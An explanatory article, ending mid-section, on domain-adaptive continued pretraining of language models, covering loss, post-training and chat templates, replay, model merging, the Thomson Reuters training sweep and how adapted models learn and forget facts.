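# Continued pretraining of language models on specialised text, and what its evaluation can miss

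## What domain-adaptive pretraining is and why it is done

Domain-adaptive pretraining means further training an already trained language model on raw text from one specialised field, such as medical articles, court decisions or a company's service manuals. Raw text means ordinary documents that nobody has labelled or turned into questions and answers. Domain-adaptive pretraining is a type of continued pretraining, in which a developer resumes a model's original training using the same procedure but new text. *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (Chen et al., 2025) uses the two terms in the same way.

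Domain-adaptive pretraining is usually done because a general model of affordable size handles the field badly and a bigger one is out of reach. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in German healthcare. Data protection rules push hospitals towards models that run on their own machines, which in practice means small ones, and small models struggle with medical vocabulary because good German medical text is scarce. The researchers filtered 7.3 million medical documents out of about 428 million German web documents and trained three existing models on them. One of these, a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, or weights), averaged 59.1% on German medical exam questions before adaptation and 65.3% afterwards. In head-to-head comparisons judged by another language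 model, its win rate against a general model three times its size rose from 9% to 31%. The larger model still won more often, but the smaller model's improvement may matter more to a hospital that cannot run the larger one.

### Tokens and the loss

Before a model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens: words, pieces of words, sometimes single characters. The model takes a run of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training goes through real documents position by position, compares those probabilities with the token that in fact came next, and adjusts the weights so that the true token becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T and a model with weights θ, it is

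L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T,

that is, the average negative log probability of each token given the tokens before it. Chen et al. write a sum where this formula has an average; over a fixed corpus both have their minimum at the same weights.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their mean, 1.39. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. (Papers often report the exponential of the loss, called perplexity, which here is 4.)

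Every token has the same weight in that average, so a large error on one important token can have little effect on it. If a 400-token passage about a drug gives the dose in a single token, and the model's probability for the correct dose falls from 0.9 to 0.09, the average loss on the passage rises by log(10)/400, which is less than 0.006. A slight improvement on the common words around the dose would more than offset that increase.

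### From continuing text to answering a person

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it only continues text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B gives George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

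That further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three kinds. Instruction fine-tuning uses example requests with good responses, and a model trained this way is called instruction-tuned. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model towards whole responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Instruction fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, except that the developer masks the prompt so that only the response tokens count.

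Even after all this, the model continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, explains at the start. A chat template turns the sequence into a conversation. It is a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends and where the reply should start. The pattern differs between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B descend from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that they would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the marker that opens the reply is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of responding to it. Base models may not be able to use the markers at all. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a study of a different question, Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when the prompts were in chat format.

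Post-training also affects when a model stops writing. A reply ends when the model generates a special end-of-sequence token or the software cuts it off. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports that instruction-tuned models are more likely to produce that token, whereas pretrained models generally cannot write anything shorter than the texts they were trained on. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) got a pretrained model to follow instructions by combining it with a few hand-written rules. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the reply, penalise repetition and shift the probabilities of 15 words. Neither study involved domain adaptation, but if such small changes in probability can make a pretrained model follow instructions, further training could plausibly undo them by accident.

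Training an instruction-tuned model on raw documents, which contain no turns or replies, carries that risk. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that it causes catastrophic forgetting of instruction following, and recommends adapting the base model first and instruction-tuning it afterwards. Developers cannot always do this, because a model's owner may withhold the base weights, as Zhang, Mai and Flek point out in *IKnow* (2025). Doll and colleagues started with instruction-tuned models and later merged each adapted model with its starting model, which restored part of the lost ability. The damage can also occur without a large corpus of documents. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers trained models on sentences stating single relations rather than on a domain. Leaving out the chat template degraded instruction following so much that they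 wrapped every training sentence in the template, as though a user had sent it.

### The alternatives

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on worked questions and answers from the field instead of documents. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and adds relevant documents to the prompt at run time. Training from scratch builds a new model without drawing on an existing one. *ADEPT* (2025) adds another option, reinforcement learning on tasks from the domain.

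The main argument against training a specialised model from scratch is the cost of computation. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on tens of trillions of tokens, as *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) notes. A developer who starts from existing weights hopes to keep some of what the model has already learned. Code is the standard example of success. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) reports that Code Llama 7B, after training on 500 billion tokens of code, matched Llama 2 70B, a general model ten times its size. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) also considers continued pretraining more practical when computation is limited, and identifies forgetting, the loss of abilities the starting model had, as the main risk.

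Many developers combine continued pretraining with supervised fine-tuning. Documents exist in bulk, while somebody has to write or generate question-answer pairs, so these developers use documents to teach the knowledge and a smaller set of pairs to teach the model how to answer. *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners* (2024) reports how much each step adds. Llama-2 7B correctly answered 9.5% of questions about a set of documents before training on them, 27.2% after continued pretraining on them, and 30.3% after instruction tuning as well. For the 70B model, the figures were 17.2%, 41.7% and 46.4%. The gains are large, but both models still got more than half of the questions wrong after training on documents that contained the answers. The training data also had to include 64 question-answer pairs, because after several passes over raw text the models struggled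 to keep to the question-answer format.

### The 2020 study

The best-known early work on the method dates from before adapted models were generally expected to hold conversations. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model with broad pretraining would still gain from a second phase of pretraining on one domain. They took RoBERTa, which had trained on over 160 GB of English text, and produced four adapted versions: one for biomedical papers (7.55 billion tokens), one for computer science papers (8.10 billion), one for news (6.66 billion) and one for Amazon reviews (2.11 billion). Each version went through its corpus once. They then fine-tuned each version on labelled examples for two classification tasks in its domain, and did the same with plain RoBERTa for comparison. As a control, they repeated every task with a version adapted to the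 wrong domain, such as the reviews model for the biomedical tasks. The scores below are F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged over five runs.

| Domain | Task | RoBERTa | Right domain | Wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | ChemProt (chemical-protein relations) | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine | RCT (role of each sentence in an abstract) | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
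| Computer science | ACL-ARC (purpose of a citation) | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science | SciERC (relations between terms) | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News | HyperPartisan (partisanship) | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News | AGNews (topic) | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| Reviews | IMDB (sentiment) | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Seven of the eight tasks improved and one stayed the same. The clearest gains were in biomedicine and computer science, whose vocabulary overlapped least with RoBERTa's original text. Some of the gains are less certain because the test sets are small. ACL-ARC, which had the biggest gain, has only 139 test examples. HyperPartisan has 65, and its scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 between runs, so its 1.6-point gain is weak evidence of improvement. The control is more convincing. Training on the relevant domain beat training on an irrelevant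 one on every task, and on five of the eight, the irrelevant domain left the model worse than no adaptation would have. This suggests that the benefit came mostly from the relevance of the text, and that more training on irrelevant text could do harm.

Gururangan and colleagues also tried training only on a task's own unlabelled text, which was nearly 60 times faster in the case they timed. This method beat domain-adaptive pretraining on five tasks, although doing both in sequence generally worked best. After domain-adaptive pretraining on news, the loss on documents kept out of training rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, but performance held steady on one news task and improved slightly on the other, so loss did not fully track usefulness.

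RoBERTa is an encoder trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, whereas the decoder models behind current chat assistants are trained to predict the next token. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) describes both objectives. The difference in output is more important here. After fine-tuning, each of the 2020 models chose one label from a list of 2 to 13. A model that outputs only a label can choose the wrong one, but it cannot ramble, switch languages or comply with a request it should refuse.

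Today's adapted models write text, but much of the scoring still resembles that of 2020. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the German group, examines eight instruction-tuned models that were trained on a medical corpus of 9.5 billion tokens and then produced free-text answers to medical prompts. It notes that existing studies of such adaptation typically track only the loss or the accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

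### Deployment failure

A deployment failure is harmful, wrong or unusable behaviour in the setting where people use the model. The following three examples are invented.

A hospital pharmacist asks a language model adapted to medical text for the starting dose of a blood thinner for a patient with poor kidney function. The model gives a dose ten times too high, in a reply that is written like a formulary entry and includes the right units and sensible cautions.

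A technician asks a manufacturer's support model how to reset a pump controller. The model gives the correct four steps, then adds a fifth that is for a different pump. It continues with a parts list, a copyright notice and the opening of another manual until the software cuts it off.

Suppose a man asks a legal model to draft a false witness statement. The original model declined such requests, but the adapted model, after training on a few billion tokens of court filings, writes the statement.

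These cases are made up, but real models can also score well and answer badly. One of the models that Doll and colleagues adapted and merged, built on Mistral-7B, averaged 56.5% on the German medical exams, up from 49.7%. When GPT-4.1 checked 216 of its written answers for faults, it found mixed languages in 207, compared with 12 for the starting model. The exam score did not reveal this problem. Their Qwen2.5 models did not have it, so it is not inevitable.

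Supervised fine-tuning, a different kind of training, can produce a similar gap. *InstructReplay* (2026) applied standard fine-tuning to three instruction-tuned models, using 9,600 short question-answer pairs from two domains. The models stayed within three points of their original scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored here by the probability of each option. On four benchmarks that required written answers, they lost an average of 35 points. On one of these, the share of responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

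A developer who checked only held-out loss and an exam score might well have released the pharmacist's model, the technician's model and the legal model. Which test would have revealed each model's fault?

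## Carrying out the training run

Some of those faults are easier to prevent during training than to find afterwards. The developer has to decide which text to use, how intensively to train on it, which version of the model to start from and whether to blend the trained model with the original. *Thomson*, an August 2026 report by Chen, Parker and colleagues, gives the fullest recent account of these decisions. It describes models that the information company Thomson Reuters adapted for law, tax and journalism, starting from two open-weight, instruction-tuned Qwen models with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters. The results are Thomson Reuters' own. Continued pretraining was also only one of several stages, so the finished models' scores are poor evidence of what it contributed.

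### Selecting and cleaning the corpus

A developer with no archive can filter the web. Doll and colleagues had a general language model, Mixtral-8x7B, label about 260,000 German web documents as medical or not, and three people checked a sample of 100. They then trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole German collection, which took about 400 GPU-hours. The classifier had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.8, so about one in twenty of the documents it kept was not medical, and it missed a fifth of the medical ones. Both figures were measured against Mixtral's labels, which also contained errors. The classifier selected documents by topic, and the web collection includes forum posts and blogs, so a post recommending the wrong dose could pass as medical text.

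Thomson Reuters worked with DatologyAI, a data-curation company, to reduce a pool of more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text to 200 billion. The pipeline converted every source to one format, removed exact duplicates, capped documents at 256,000 tokens, and filtered out text that was very short, repetitive or badly formatted. It then gave extra weight to documents that resembled the model's intended work.

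Chen and colleagues developed these rules on two models of about 8 billion parameters, using public text in place of the private archive. Small experiments like these help only if the test scores respond to training. The team therefore scored twelve checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, to find the tasks on which later checkpoints did better. Fewer than a third of the tasks had a rank correlation above 0.7 between score and number of training tokens seen. A developer who picks a corpus by comparing small models on a few popular benchmarks could easily be misled by noise.

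### Removing test items

If exam questions are in the corpus, the model can learn the answers, and a later exam score will overstate its knowledge. The Thomson pipeline checked every training source for sequences of 13 tokens that also appeared in the evaluation material, a method known as 13-gram decontamination.

The pipeline ran this check before the selection and rewriting steps. The order matters because selection favours documents that resemble the target tasks, so it would favour leaked test questions most of all. Rewriting would then make them harder to detect, because a paraphrased question may share no run of 13 tokens with the original.

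For the same reason, the check can miss a web page that discusses an exam question in different words or translates it. It also doesn't cover test items that the starting model saw in its original pretraining. People who adapt an open-weights model usually can't inspect that data, so the fairest figure to report is the change from the starting model's score on the same test.

### Rewriting documents

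The Thomson training mixture was about one third proprietary documents, one third synthetic rewrites of those documents, and one third general replay data. In one example, the source is a court opinion about prisoners challenging their transfer, and it contains page artefacts and dense strings of citations. The rewrite is a case study that states the legal questions, works through them and ends with questions and answers.

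Chen and colleagues wanted text somewhere between raw documents and post-training material, so that an instruction-tuned model would be less likely to drift away from answering. Zhang and colleagues had the same aim, but they formatted the training tasks themselves as instruction-response pairs.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data contains hallucinations, and they plan to target these in their next round of curation. They had people assess the candidate generator models but did not use those assessments to vet individual documents. The court example shortens full citations to the names of the main cases, which makes the passage easier to learn from but removes details a lawyer would need. Anyone adapting a model to dosing tables or part numbers would do well to check the figures in a sample of rewrites against the originals, and to keep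 the originals in the mixture, as Thomson did.

### Replay

Replay, a method established before the current models, mixes general text into the domain corpus so that the model keeps training on the kind of text it learned from earlier. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) combined replay with re-warming, which raises the learning rate again after the original pretraining has lowered it. They then lowered the rate a second time. Their models matched the loss and average benchmark score of models retrained from scratch on the old and new data together. The new data were another general English corpus or German text, so the study did not test domain adaptation in the narrow sense.

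Under a fixed budget, every token of replay replaces a token of domain text. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this replacement when training on legal text and on German. Four of its six authors also worked on Thomson, so the two are not independent. The table gives the results for three models trained on German. Forgetting is measured against the starting model, and lower is better in every column.

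| Model | Replay share | Loss on German text | Rise in loss on general text | Forgetting on multiple-choice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 1.793 | 0.419 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Nemotron-30B | none | 1.812 | 0.437 | 0.050 |
| Nemotron-30B | 32% | 1.818 | 0.130 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | none | 1.777 | 0.483 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32% | 1.753 | 0.027 | 0.044 |

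Adding replay raised the loss on German slightly for two models and lowered it for the third. But it did not improve the last two columns equally. In the larger Qwen model, replay removed about 94% of the rise in general loss but only about half of the forgetting on tasks. Thede and colleagues did not have Qwen's original pretraining data, so they used Nemotron's instead. They suggest that a model can lower its loss on such substitute text partly by learning the substitute, without recovering its earlier abilities. A developer who watches only the general loss could therefore overestimate how well replay has worked.

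One method chooses the replay text during training. It scores each domain passage by how much higher the current model's loss is than that of a specialist trained only on the domain, and each replay passage by how much higher the current model's loss is than the starting model's. The highest-scoring passages go into the next batch. For example, a replay passage whose loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.3 scores 0.3, and a domain passage with a loss of 1.9, against the specialist's 1.8, scores 0.1, so the replay passage is chosen first. The batch contains no replay text at the start, when the model has forgotten nothing, and between 19% and 32% by the end. On legal text with a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, this method reduced the rise in general loss to 0.071, from 0.125 with a fixed 10% share of replay, at the same domain loss. The method requires an extra scoring pass at every step and a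 specialist model trained beforehand.

A developer who prefers a fixed share of replay data still has to choose what goes into it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small share of replay reduces forgetting, and that replay covering a wide range of facts protects better than the same amount covering a narrower range. The quality of the replay text may matter too. In Thomson's preliminary experiments, replacing replay text derived from a public dataset with DatologyAI's curated mixture raised coding scores by an average of 5.4 points and the score on PubMedQA, a biomedical reading test, by 7.2. DatologyAI co-wrote that part of the report and sells curation, so this result especially should be checked independently.

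The original pretraining data is often secret. Kyle O'Brien, who is building the AI safety lab Geodesic Research, notes in forum comments that this makes exact replay difficult, although a developer can probably assume that the model saw most of Common Crawl, the large public web archive. The model can also write its own replay text before adaptation begins. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this eliminated forgetting in a 2-million-parameter model learning toy tasks such as sorting digits, and argues from further experiments that a model's own samples can replace real pretraining data. This could help developers who adapt models without access to the original data, but results from a toy model may not carry over to a clinical assistant. O'Brien has been surprised by how often safety researchers leave out replay altogether, and says that they then often struggle with incoherent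 output and forgetting.

### Learning rate and token budget

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Chen and colleagues chose it separately for each model size by running short pilots in which only the learning rate changed. The highest rates made training unstable and the lowest reduced the loss too slowly, so they chose the rate that gave the lowest loss while training remained stable. They found that this rate also gave the best model after merging, even though a lower rate might be expected to cause less forgetting. This is a reason to decide on the learning rate and merging together.

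After a warm-up, their learning rate fell with the inverse square root of the step number, so it was half as high at step 20,000 as at step 5,000. With this schedule, the developer can extend the run without changing the curve, whereas the more common cosine schedule requires setting the run's length in advance. The rate then fell linearly to its minimum over the last 20% of the budget. Each step processed about 4.2 million tokens, so 200 billion tokens is roughly 48,000 steps. Doll and colleagues used a simpler linear decline, with a long warm-up of 500 steps to deal with instability.

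The training loss is little help in deciding when to stop. In the Thomson runs, the loss L followed a power law in the number of tokens T, L = A · T^(−α), so each doubling of T multiplied the loss by the same factor. The loss keeps falling, but each further reduction by that factor requires twice as much additional text as the one before.

Repetition limits training sooner when the corpus is smaller. When Thede and colleagues trained on domain corpora of about 5 billion tokens without replay, the loss on held-out domain text stopped improving after about two passes. Doll and colleagues also made two passes.

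Cost may decide whether an organisation can do continued pretraining. For the larger Thomson model, it occupied 128 Nvidia B200 GPUs for about 12 days and used just over half of the computation of the whole training run. Chen and colleagues put the GPU cost of that run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole programme, including staff, experiments and infrastructure, at about $40 million, so a budget based on the GPU cost alone would be far too small.

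### Base or instruction-tuned

A base model has no chat behaviour for continued pretraining to damage, but developers who want that behaviour must add it afterwards. One way is to merge the adapted model with an instruction-tuned version of the same base model. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes a clinical model made this way. The researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 282 billion tokens of PubMed literature, clinical guidelines and de-identified hospital notes, then merged it with Meta's instruction-tuned version. Zhang and colleagues describe a related method from 2024, which adds an "instruction vector" to the weights of the adapted base model. The vector is the difference between the instruction-tuned weights and the original base weights.

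Chen and colleagues start from an instruction-tuned model because its post-training was expensive and whoever adapts the model may be unable to reproduce it. They accept that training on documents disproportionately harms the abilities gained in post-training. Doll and colleagues followed an earlier biomedical model, and say that the best order of training stages is unsettled and that studies disagree.

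The choice between base weights and an instruction-tuned model depends largely on what the team can do after the run. A team with good instruction data and the means to do its own post-training has more reason to use base weights, if the owner has released them. A hospital or manufacturer without those means will probably start from the instruction-tuned model, and will then need a way to repair the damage that continued pretraining does to the model's ability to follow instructions.

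### Merging

The usual repair is to combine the adapted weights with the starting weights. *Model Merging* (2026) describes the practice as common but less systematically studied. In linear merging, each weight of the new model is

θ_merged = (1 − a) · θ_start + a · θ_adapted,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.40 before adaptation and 0.60 afterwards, a = 0.25 gives 0.45. The merged model has gone a quarter of the way from the starting model to the adapted one. Merging needs no further training, so a developer can produce many versions from one run and test them all.

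Spherical interpolation takes a curved path between the same two models. If each set of weights is treated as an arrow from a common origin, linear merging moves along the straight line between the two tips. An arrow to the middle of that line is shorter than either original. Spherical interpolation avoids this shortening by rotating one arrow towards the other at a steady rate. If the two arrows already point in nearly the same direction, the two methods give nearly the same model.

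Doll and colleagues merged their further-trained models with the original weights by spherical interpolation, using different proportions for different layers and components. Continued pretraining had raised the three models' average scores on the German medical exams by 6.6, 5.8 and 1.6 points. Merging added a further 0.1, 0.4 and 1.4 points, all within the standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7. Moving partway back to the original weights therefore preserved the medical gains, but a merged model can still write badly, as their Mistral model did when it mixed languages in its answers.

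The best value of a varies from case to case. *Soro* (2026) describes adapting Google's Gemma 3 to Tajik, a language rather than a specialised field. The best merge was about 80% adapted model and 20% original. The Tajik model had already been instruction-tuned before the merge, which may explain why it needed so little of the original.

### The Thomson sweep

Chen and colleagues first tried to avoid the damage by training more gently, using lower learning rates, shorter runs and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights in place of the full model. Each method reduced the loss of general ability but weakened the domain learning by a similar amount. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining, either in the domain or in general ability.

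They then ran a sweep over three settings:

- a learning rate of 2, 5, 10 or 20 millionths
- a budget of 20, 40, 100 or 200 billion tokens
- a merge ratio from 1:9 (one part adapted to nine parts original, or a = 0.1) to 10:0, which means no merging

Every resulting model received the same amount of post-training. To put the runs on one scale, Chen and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by the number of tokens and called the product "CPT strength", meant as an index of how far training moves the weights. For the weakest and strongest runs it is

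weakest: 0.000002 × 20,000,000,000 = 40,000

strongest: 0.00002 × 200,000,000,000 = 4,000,000

so the strongest run was 100 times as strong as the weakest. The index is crude. The lowest learning rate with the largest budget gives 400,000, and so does the highest rate with the smallest budget, although the first model has read ten times as much text.

The best models came from strong training followed by a conservative merge, which keeps less of the adapted weights. They outperformed both the gentler alternatives and the model without continued pretraining, in the target domain and in general ability. The improvement over the model without continued pretraining is more surprising, because a developer would normally expect to lose some general ability when adding domain knowledge.

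One possible explanation is that strong training moves the weights far in a useful direction but also does a lot of incidental damage, and that moving them partway back undoes more of the damage than of the learning. The sweep does not test this. Chen and colleagues plot standardised scores, which rank the models but do not show how many exam points or correct answers separate them. They measure general ability with CapTrack, a collection of existing benchmarks for tracking forgetting. In describing this stage, they do not give the merge ratio used in the released models.

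The biggest reservation is that Thomson's post-training, after the merge, included preference data made specifically to restore weakened abilities, followed by reinforcement learning. The sweep did not test releasing a model straight after merging. Thede and colleagues scored merged models without such a repair stage and found that merging gave stronger domain learning than their replay method but substantially more forgetting. Their merged models were trained with no replay, whereas a third of Thomson's mixture was replay, so both results can be right. For a team with little post-training of its own, they are a reason to use replay as well as merging, and to be wary of copying Thomson's aggressive settings.

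### Introducing domain text earlier

All of this assumes that the domain text is added after the original pretraining has finished. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (March 2026) argues that this is often too late. DatologyAI also curated Thomson's corpus for a run of the kind the paper criticises.

The researchers pretrained 1-billion-parameter models, each on 200 billion tokens of general web text with a small share of domain text mixed in, which they call specialised pretraining. They tested shares of 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The three domains were symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, each with about 300 million tokens. At a 2% share, a model read 4 billion domain tokens, or the same domain text about 13 times. Every model, including the one that had seen no domain text, then trained on the domain documents alone until its loss on held-out domain text stopped falling.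 The paper calls this step fine-tuning, but it amounts to domain-adaptive pretraining without replay.

| Domain | Reduction in final domain loss | Saving in pretraining tokens for the same loss | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

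A figure above 100% in the last column means the small model outperformed the one three times its size. The reductions in loss look tiny beside the other columns because loss falls slowly with more text or more parameters. On four-option multiple-choice tests, specialised pretraining raised scores by up to 6 points in mathematics and up to 4 in music theory. The models also forgot less in the final step because they began it closer to the domain and needed to change less.

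Replay, which mixes general text into the final step, did not produce the same benefit as early exposure to domain text. When the researchers repeated that step on the music corpus with 0%, 10% and 20% general text, the model with early exposure reached a lower domain loss than the standard model each time. Even without replay, it beat the standard model with 10% replay. They attribute the advantage to reduced overfitting. When domain text makes up a small part of each batch, the general text keeps the model from memorising it, whereas a model trained on domain text alone began to overfit after about five passes.

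These comparisons are well controlled, but they use models of at most 3 billion parameters, and none tests how an instruction-tuned assistant would answer a user. The advantage also depends on the amount of text. With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing could do harm in long runs because the same material was repeated too often. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music at a 1% share during the last 20 billion tokens worked better.

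Most adapters cannot act on the main recommendation. A hospital that downloads Qwen or Llama gets a model that has already been pretrained, and repeating the pretraining would cost far more than the adaptation. DatologyAI argues that a smaller specialised model is cheaper to run, and estimates that the savings cover the extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use. Few hospitals or manufacturers will get near that volume. The experiment still gives them a reason to be careful with small corpora, because a model trained repeatedly on a few hundred manuals and nothing else is likely to memorise them. In the music runs, mixing in 10% general text delayed memorisation but did not prevent it.

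## What the training changes in the model

A model that has memorised a manual may still be unable to answer a question about it. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token of a document, but users rarely prompt it with the document's own text. The training can also interfere with the model's knowledge of facts it had already learned and weaken abilities unrelated to the field.

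### Reproducing a sentence and using a fact

Suppose the manual for a fictional pump contains the sentence "To reset the P-40 controller, hold the green button for six seconds", and the reset time appears nowhere else in the corpus. Training raises the probability of "six" after the exact words that precede it. The model can do this by connecting "six" with the P-40, with the phrase "hold the green button for", or with the paragraph that always comes before the sentence. Any of these connections lowers the loss, but only the one with the P-40 helps when a technician asks, "How long do I press reset on a P-40?"

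If the corpus also contains "Six seconds on the green button resets a P-40" and "The P-40 restarts after a six-second press", with different text around each sentence, the neighbouring words no longer predict the number reliably. Only the pairing of the P-40 with six seconds stays the same, so the model is more likely to learn it.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a series of papers, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of 100,000 made-up people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half. Part 3.2 reports that the models answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly when each person had a single biography, but over 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in shuffled order.

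Training on the questions and biographies together, instead of adding the questions afterwards, also helped. Models trained this way scored over 85% even with a single biography per person. They seem to have learned from the questions how to store facts about half of the people, and to have stored facts about the other half the same way.

Biographies of invented people are much simpler than court judgments, and these models did not start with the broad knowledge of an adapted Llama or Qwen. The 9.7% result therefore can't be used to predict how a real project will do, but it may explain why the Llama-2 models described earlier got more than half of their questions wrong after training on documents that contained the answers.

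A fact often appears only once in a specialised corpus, so developers have started generating extra text that expresses it in different ways. Yang and colleagues did this for small corpora in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). They picked out the entities in each document, had a language model write many passages about how those entities relate, and continued pretraining on the passages. Thomson's rewritten court opinions similarly give the model a second wording of each document.

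### How an adapted model learns biomedical facts

A public exam is a poor measure of how much a model has learned from a particular corpus, because it may cover facts that aren't in the corpus. Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, avoid this by writing the test from the training text. Their procedure, AdaXEval, selects sentences that mention at least two biomedical entities and that three language models rate with high confidence as stating a fact. GPT-4.1 then turns each fact into a fill-in-the-blank sentence close to the original and a question in different words. For example, the fact that insulin controls blood sugar becomes "Blood sugar level can be controlled by ____" and a question about which substance helps manage glycemic levels. Each item also has three wrong options. The procedure produced 3,236 usable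 items in English and 2,553 in Japanese from 10,000 pairs of abstracts.

The researchers then continued the pretraining of llm-jp-3-13B, a Japanese-English model with 13 billion parameters, on half a billion tokens of biomedical text, once in English and once in Japanese. Each run made four passes over the text. Each test item had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers counted the option with the lowest average loss as the model's answer. The table shows, for each model, the share of items that went from wrong to right after training and the share that went from right to wrong. Differences of 0.1 are due to rounding.

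| Training language | Test | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original wording | 27.1% | 3.7% | 23.5 |
| English | Paraphrase | 26.1% | 4.1% | 22.1 |
| English | Questions in Japanese | 12.7% | 9.2% | 3.6 |
| Japanese | Original wording | 33.9% | 3.7% | 30.2 |
| Japanese | Paraphrase | 23.0% | 4.2% | 18.9 |
| Japanese | Questions in English | 10.6% | 7.5% | 3.1 |

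The models kept most of their English gain when the test items were paraphrased, but lost more than a third of their Japanese gain. The training text included automatically generated questions and answers as well as the abstracts, which may have made the results on paraphrases better than raw documents alone would. Even so, the models got about 45% of the paraphrased items wrong after four passes over the text.

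Hardly any of what the models learned in one language carried over to the other. In the language they had not trained on, they got some new questions right but began getting nearly as many others wrong. To improve the transfer, Zhao and colleagues doubled the training by adding another half-billion tokens that linked English to Japanese. Translations of medical abstracts raised the Japanese score by only about 3 points. Translations from the general web or from other sciences did no better than English medical text alone. A German hospital that trains a model on English journal articles should therefore not assume that staff who ask in German will be able to get those facts from it.

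### Right answers that become less likely

In these runs, the loss on the correct answers to the fill-in-the-blank sentences fell early in training, then rose as the model overfitted to the exact wording of the corpus. Accuracy kept improving even then because the loss on the wrong answers rose faster, an effect Zhao and colleagues call loss shielding.

In an example with invented numbers, the correct option has a loss of 3.0 before training and the wrong ones have losses of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, so the model picks a wrong answer. After training, the loss of the correct option has risen to 3.3 and the losses of the others to 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1. The model now picks the correct answer and gains a mark, although it has become less likely to write that answer. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 3.7 and 7.2 billion parameters. They acknowledge that they did not examine what the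 models write when given no options.

To see how closely the learning was tied to the original text, they altered training passages and measured the loss on the altered versions. Replacing words with synonyms raised the loss least, deleting or reordering words raised it more, and inserting random words raised it most. When they rewrote whole sentences, changing the syntax but keeping the vocabulary raised the loss less than changing the vocabulary. Sentences from late in a document had a higher loss when the model saw them without the preceding text. Someone generating rewrites for training would therefore do well to vary the vocabulary and state facts outside their usual context, since users will do both.

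### Side effects of new facts

Teaching a model new facts can make it less reliable about old ones. The best-known evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on question-answer pairs and varied how many contained facts it did not know. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions that its existing knowledge should have covered. One worry is that training on unfamiliar answers teaches a model to produce answers it has no basis for.

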